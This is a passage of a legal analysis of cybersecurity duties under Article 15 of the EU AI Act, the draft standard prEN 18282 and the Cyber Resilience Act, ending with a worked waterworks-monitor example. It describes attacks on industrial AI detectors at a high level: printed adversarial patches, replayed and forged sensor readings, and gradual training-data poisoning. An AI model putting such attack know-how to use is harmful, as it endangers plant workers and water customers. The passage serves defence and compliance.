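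Paragraph 4 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). The gradual poisoning attack in the SWaT experiments relied on such a loop. Only readings that raised no alarm entered the next round of training, so the detector's own output selected its future data. Nolte and colleagues read the rule as applying to systems that learn online, while feedback loops in other systems may still matter under paragraph 1. A detector that a plant retrains every week might or might not count as learning online, but the poisoning risk is the same either way.

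### Insiders and "unauthorised third parties"

Article 15(5) requires systems to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their "use, outputs or ...". An intruder on the plant network clearly qualifies as an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether a worker who wears a patch to keep a robot from stopping does.

One reading defines a third party by status, as anyone other than the provider and the company that uses the system. Employees count as part of the company, so paragraph 5 would not cover the worker with the patch or a production manager who raises an alarm threshold to meet a quota. Recital 76 supports this reading because it refers to "malicious third parties", and a worker who wants to avoid stoppages means no harm.

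On the other reading, anyone who is not permitted to change the output is unauthorised, regardless of who employs them. This suits the purpose of the Act better, since a patch is equally dangerous whether an employee or a visitor wears it. The list of attacks later in Article 15(5) also contains no reference to third parties. But this reading makes the word "third" redundant.

The status reading fits the words better, and it leaves a smaller gap than it seems to. Article 9 requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and workers have long bypassed machine guards. The provider of a person detector therefore has to consider the worker's patch as part of risk management, even if paragraph 5 does not apply. Paragraph 4 could also cover the worker, since it includes errors that arise from a system's "interaction with natural persons", but Nolte and colleagues limit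 that paragraph to unintentional causes.

A contractor who services a sensor is easier to classify as an unauthorised third party. The contractor is a third party because they work for neither the provider nor the plant. Falsifying the sensor's readings is unauthorised because the contractor only has permission to open its housing.

### Is a printed pattern an attack on a "system vulnerability"?

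Holding a pattern in front of a camera to mislead an AI system falls under Article 15(5), even though the attacker does not break into anything. The provision lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the attacks that providers have to address. The Act defines input data as data provided to a system or "directly acquired" by it, which includes the camera's image of the pattern.

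Paragraph 5 uses the term "system vulnerabilities" in its general duty and "AI specific vulnerabilities" in its list of attacks. Nolte and colleagues propose treating a weakness as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with one that cannot learn, such as a set of rules written by engineers.

A patch printed on a shirt can fool a person detector but does not affect a light curtain, so it exploits an AI-specific vulnerability. Replayed readings can work without any AI in the system. At Natanz they deceived ordinary control logic and human operators, so the weakness lies in the data path rather than in a model. Replay still exploits a system vulnerability, and the general duty in paragraph 5 covers it. Forged readings are an intermediate case. At SWaT, hand-written rules caught most of the altered data but missed the adaptive attack, so replacing the neural network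 with rules protected only against attackers who did not expect the rules.

The list ends with "model flaws", a term without a fixed meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues interpret it as flaws that let an attacker exploit AI-specific vulnerabilities. An example would be the BATADAL detector that a flat line could stop from raising an alarm.

### Protecting the system or the model

Most of the experiments measured how a model behaves under attack, but Article 15 applies to AI systems. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this difference in *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), which analysed the Act while it was still a proposal. The centre concluded that the requirement applies to the whole system and not directly to its components, so a system can comply even if its model is weak, as long as other measures reduce the risk effectively.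 It added that this may not always be possible, and that some high-risk systems based on emerging technologies may be unable to comply at all.

Nolte and colleagues argue that providers must assess each component and then derive the system's performance from the results, because the list in paragraph 5 names training data, pre-trained components and inputs.

The two views are compatible if a provider has to assess every component but does not have to repair every weakness where it occurs. At WADI, an intruder with a copy of the detector and control of one PLC reduced the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12. On the Joint Research Centre's view, a waterworks could keep this detector if signed readings and an independent instrument compensated for this weakness. Under the approach of Nolte and colleagues, the provider would still have to measure the reduced recall and take it into account.

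If a detector and a second check each miss one attack in ten and their failures are independent, together they miss one in a hundred. If both read the same falsified sensor, they fail together, and the second check adds almost no protection.

The boundary of the system is also unclear. A company that sells a camera and a person detector does not usually supply the safety laser scanner beside them. Recital 76 (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website) includes the underlying ICT infrastructure "as appropriate", but a scanner is part of the machine. The provider can make the scanner a condition of use in the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the plant to follow. Without that condition, the provider would be relying on protection that some customers may not have.

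This also makes an omission in paragraph 5 matter less. The paragraph requires technical solutions but, unlike paragraph 4, does not mention organisational ones, such as locks on sensor housings and checks on visitors. Nolte and colleagues note that the plant has to take such measures anyway to use the system as instructed.

### "Where appropriate" and the five tasks

The solutions for AI-specific vulnerabilities must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A provider can reasonably leave out measures against an attack that cannot occur. For example, an autoencoder trained from scratch on a plant's own readings contains no pre-trained components, so model poisoning through such components cannot occur. PatchCore uses a public pre-trained network, so its provider would have to consider where the network file came from.

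The wording is less clear when an attack can occur but no good defence exists. Certified defences against patches, for example, take so much computing time that a robot cell may not be able to use them. "Where appropriate" could then excuse the provider from using that defence, but not from controlling the consequences of an attack, which a scanner can do.

The experiments deal almost entirely with the first two of the five tasks, prevention and detection. Adversarial training prevents some attacks, and a watermark detects some replays. A provider who presents only a hardened model has addressed only prevention. Few researchers have examined what a plant should do in the minutes after an alarm, or how it can remove falsified data from a model that has already learned from them.

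### The draft standard prEN 18282

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted a standard to define these terms, prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It supports only Article 15(5), so other standards cover robustness and accuracy. It can also be used for systems that are not high-risk, so a car maker could apply it voluntarily to the camera that inspects brake parts.

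The draft leads a provider through the work in the order of its clauses:

| Clause | What the provider works out |
|---|---|
| 5 | A documented framework that links threats, vulnerabilities and measures |
| 6 | The relevant circumstances, including the operating context and the assets to protect |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities |
| 8 | Threats |
| 9 | The resulting risks and whether they are acceptable |
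| 10 | Measures for each type of attack, sorted by the five tasks in Article 15(5) |
| 11 | Tests, including adversarial tests and acceptance criteria |
| 12 | Documentation, including instructions for use |

This order matches the Act, which makes solutions depend on "the relevant circumstances and the risks". A provider who starts with clause 10 and buys a hardened model skips the step of checking whether anyone can reach the model's inputs.

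The part on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. These assumptions can determine the result. At WADI, recall under an attack through one PLC's signals ranged from 0.12 to 0.45, depending on what the attacker knew. A provider who tested only against the least informed attacker would report recall almost four times as high as the detector achieves against an attacker with a copy of the model.

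The draft has a separate clause for acceptance criteria and, according to its scope, will provide objective criteria for deciding whether a solution is adequate. To be useful, a criterion would have to specify the attacker's knowledge and access as well as a minimum score. For example, a test can confirm or refute "recall of at least 0.6 against an intruder who has the model and controls any one PLC", but "recall of at least 0.6" alone means little.

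Principle 4 of the draft states that not all cybersecurity risks can be eliminated and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack. This agrees with Article 9 and with the experiments, in which nearly every uncertified defence lost some performance under a strong attack.

Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a small engine controller that cannot run a computationally heavy defence. It could also become a loophole, because the provider writes the justification, and for water supply no outside body has to check it before sale. A good justification would include test results showing that the alternative handles the same attack, rather than state only that adversarial training was too expensive.

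### Small changes and replayed readings

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input that differs from a typical or expected one by a "small perturbation" and leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The Act refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake and sets no limit on the size of the change. The table compares the two definitions for manipulations from the earlier experiments.

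| Manipulation | Designed to cause a mistake (the Act) | Small perturbation (the draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection image changed by at most 8 brightness levels | Yes | Yes |
| Printed patch on a person's chest | Yes | Doubtful, since the area is small but the change within it is not |
| Tank level that rises by a millimetre a second | Yes | Yes at first, but not after ten minutes, when it is 60 centimetres wrong |
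| Flat line at a sensor's average | Yes | No |
| Replayed normal readings | Disputable | No |

The draft groups the relevant measures under the title "Adversarial attacks or model evasion". Its definition of model evasion has no size limit, so most of these manipulations should still fall under that group. The narrow definition could matter more in testing, because a laboratory that takes it literally might run only attacks with a small ε and never test a printed patch.

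Replayed readings are the hardest to fit to the Act's wording. They are typical and contain no perturbation, so a detector that classifies them as normal is correct about the data it received. On a strict interpretation, the model has made no mistake. But its conclusion about the plant is wrong, and the attacker chose the data to cause that error. "Mistake" can be read in this wider sense, especially as the duty in paragraph 5 also protects the system's outputs.

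Replay could also fall under the draft's definition of data poisoning, which includes the poisoning of data used during inference, when a finished model is in use. The draft's notes count sensor data as inference data, so a literal reading would make a replay at a waterworks a form of poisoning. This is rather odd, because researchers reserve that word for attacks on training data.

The classification matters because the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. If replay counts as a conventional network attack, a provider could follow the whole standard and still have no protection against it. An annex sets out which of the Act's requirements the draft is meant to cover, and a system would be presumed to comply only with those. The provider of a water monitor would then have to show separately how the system resists replay.

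### An enquiry without a published result

On 7 May 2026, CEN submitted the draft to its members for enquiry, a round of comments and voting, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page. The public in Germany could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page. The draft cost at least 149.80 euros.

The final version does not appear to have been published. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry, in a database of standards work, still lists the document as a draft. Companies cannot rely on it for a presumption that they comply with Article 15 until the standards bodies publish the final version and the European Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

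CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the two bodies to skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive and deal with the comments in the next version, which could speed up publication. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. The phrase "small perturbation" could therefore still appear in the first published standard even if someone objected to it in July.

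The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters for Article 15 because whoever writes the acceptance criteria will largely decide what "appropriate" means in practice.

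The European Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. These could settle questions that a technical standard cannot, such as whether an employee is a third party.

### The Cyber Resilience Act as another way to comply

Providers may be able to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 through another law. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system that falls within this law is deemed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets three conditions:

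- the product meets the essential cybersecurity requirements
- the manufacturer has the required processes for handling vulnerabilities
- the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's signed statement that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires

The provider must still meet the accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The Omnibus copied the deeming rule into Article 42(3) of the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

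Because of the last condition, a manufacturer cannot claim compliance with Article 15 by encrypting the product's traffic while ignoring attacks on the model. The declaration would not demonstrate the required level of protection. The main benefit of the rule is that one assessment and one set of documents can serve both laws.

It is less certain whether the essential requirements themselves cover adversarial examples. They never mention AI, and the closest one requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of stored, transmitted or otherwise processed data against manipulation "not authorised by the user", and to report corruptions. This fits forged and replayed readings on the network well. It also covers an employee who alters data without permission, because the phrase is not limited to third parties. But it does not fit a printed patch, since the camera records the scene accurately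 and nobody changes the data afterwards.

Products must also reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The law defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a detector that misses people behind a printed plate is certainly susceptible. But the requirement applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment, and a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an adversary can use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Without these limits, the requirement would keep almost every neural person detector off the market, which can hardly be the intention. A camera that can only slow a robot, while a separate scanner stops it, would be more likely to pass than a camera that can mute the scanner.

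Under Recital 51, the manufacturer's risk assessment for a high-risk system should take into account AI-specific vulnerabilities "such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Recitals are not binding on their own, but together with the last condition of Article 12, this one makes it hard to argue that a manufacturer may ignore patches.

The Cyber Resilience Act has a clearer rule on replayed data than Article 15 does, but Article 15 is clearer on patterns placed in front of a camera.

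Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 begins to apply to water supply. A provider who puts a system on the market during those nine days would have to show compliance with Article 15 in some other way. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements only after a substantial modification. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are further along than those for Article 15(5). The telecommunications standards body ETSI began the approval process for 17 standards in August 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). A first European standard came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

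The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities already applies, including to older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report them to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. If susceptibility to an adversarial patch counts as a vulnerability, a manufacturer that learns of such an attack on its detector would have to report it. Every two years, ENISA is to prepare a technical report on trends for the Cooperation Group, where EU governments coordinate their cybersecurity work. The authorities, if not the public, could therefore eventually learn from the notifications whether attacks on industrial AI happen in the field.

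The deeming rule has little effect for robots because Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Recital 53 of the Cyber Resilience Act states only that complying with that Act could make it easier to meet the Machinery Regulation's rules on corruption and control systems, and that the manufacturer must demonstrate the overlap.

### A water monitor, duty by duty

Suppose a company sells a monitor to a waterworks that its government has designated as a critical entity. The monitor reads 60 signals a second from four PLCs, including tank levels, flows, pump states and the chlorine content of the water. An autoencoder reconstructs the readings, and if the residuals stay high for a minute, the monitor closes the valve to the supply network and alerts an operator. The company sells it to keep unsafe water away from customers, so it is a safety component and high-risk.

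The provider first records the circumstances in which the monitor will operate. The PLCs use Modbus without authentication. A contractor services the chlorine analyser twice a year. The waterworks treats 500 cubic metres an hour, and the water spends half an hour in a 250-cubic-metre contact tank before it reaches the valve. The assets include the model file, the training recordings and the alarm threshold.

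**Vulnerabilities and threats.** Anyone on the network can forge readings, and a copy of the model would make forgeries much more effective. Averaging over 60 signals dilutes a single abnormal one. Monthly retraining allows gradual poisoning. The provider lists an intruder from the internet, the contractor and an employee as people who could exploit these weaknesses. The employee may not be a third party under Article 15(5), but belongs in the risk management under Article 9.

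**Risks.** The provider considers an intruder who raises the chlorine dose from 0.5 to 2 grams per cubic metre and fakes normal readings. The overdosed water starts to leave the contact tank after half an hour. A monitor that uses only the PLCs' readings would not raise an alarm. The provider judges this risk unacceptable and has to reduce it.

**Measures.** The table sorts them by the five tasks.

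| Task | Measure against falsified readings | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Accept only signed readings, which a gateway beside each PLC produces, and store the model away from the PLC network | Provider and waterworks |
| Detect | Compare the weight of the chlorine store with the dose that the PLC reports | Provider |
| Respond | Close the valve, alert the operator and change to manual dosing | Provider and waterworks |
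| Resolve | Restore trusted PLC code and delete the affected readings before the next training | Waterworks, following the instructions |
| Control | Fit a dosing pump that cannot deliver more than 2 grams per cubic metre at normal flow | Waterworks |

The weight check does not need a neural network. At the normal dose, the store loses 250 grams an hour, and at four times the dose it loses 1,000. A scale that can detect a difference of 100 grams reveals the change after eight minutes, 22 minutes before the water reaches the valve. If the intruder raises the dose by only 10%, the scale needs four hours, but the water is then hardly different from normal. The scale's cable has to run directly to the monitor, because a compromised PLC could falsify the weight too.

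The provider tests the complete monitor on a simulator against an intruder who can only listen, one who controls a PLC and has a copy of the model, and one who also knows about the scale. The provider sets a limit of 5% on the share of dangerous states the monitor may miss in each case. If the true miss rate were 5%, 59 independent runs without a miss would occur only about 5% of the time, so the provider needs at least 59 runs with no misses to be reasonably confident that the monitor meets the limit. The 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset would not be enough, since even a perfect result on them is compatible with a miss rate of 8%. These statistics apply only to the kinds of attack tested, and a new kind could evade the monitor more often.

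The instructions have to declare the monitor's accuracy and explain the conditions that affect its security. They should state that the protection assumes a scale with its own cable and signed readings. The waterworks then has to follow the instructions, and an inspector can see which protections depend on the provider and which on the waterworks.

For water supply, the provider carries out the AI Act's conformity assessment itself. The product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, so the provider can use a declaration under that law to show compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The unprotected Modbus traffic is an obstacle, but Recital 55 of the Cyber Resilience Act covers products that must follow an older standard for compatibility. The manufacturer can justify this in the risk assessment and reduce the risk in other ways, for instance by limiting the product to trusted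 environments. Here the gateways reduce the risk.

The provider could try to avoid Article 15 by selling the same software purely as an intrusion detector. The software would then probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, but the Cyber Resilience Act lists intrusion detection systems among its important products, in a class that requires an outside assessment instead of a self-assessment. A utility that builds the monitor for its own use is a provider under the AI Act, but it cannot use the deeming rule because it does not place a product on the market.

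After delivery, the provider retrains the autoencoder every month on recent readings. It excludes periods when the scale and the PLC disagreed, even if the autoencoder raised no alarm, to keep performance consistent and break the feedback loop. It then repeats the attack runs on the new version and compares the results with those of both the previous month's version and the first version. The comparison with the first version is needed because a detector that loses one percentage point a month passes every monthly comparison but is 12 points worse after a year.
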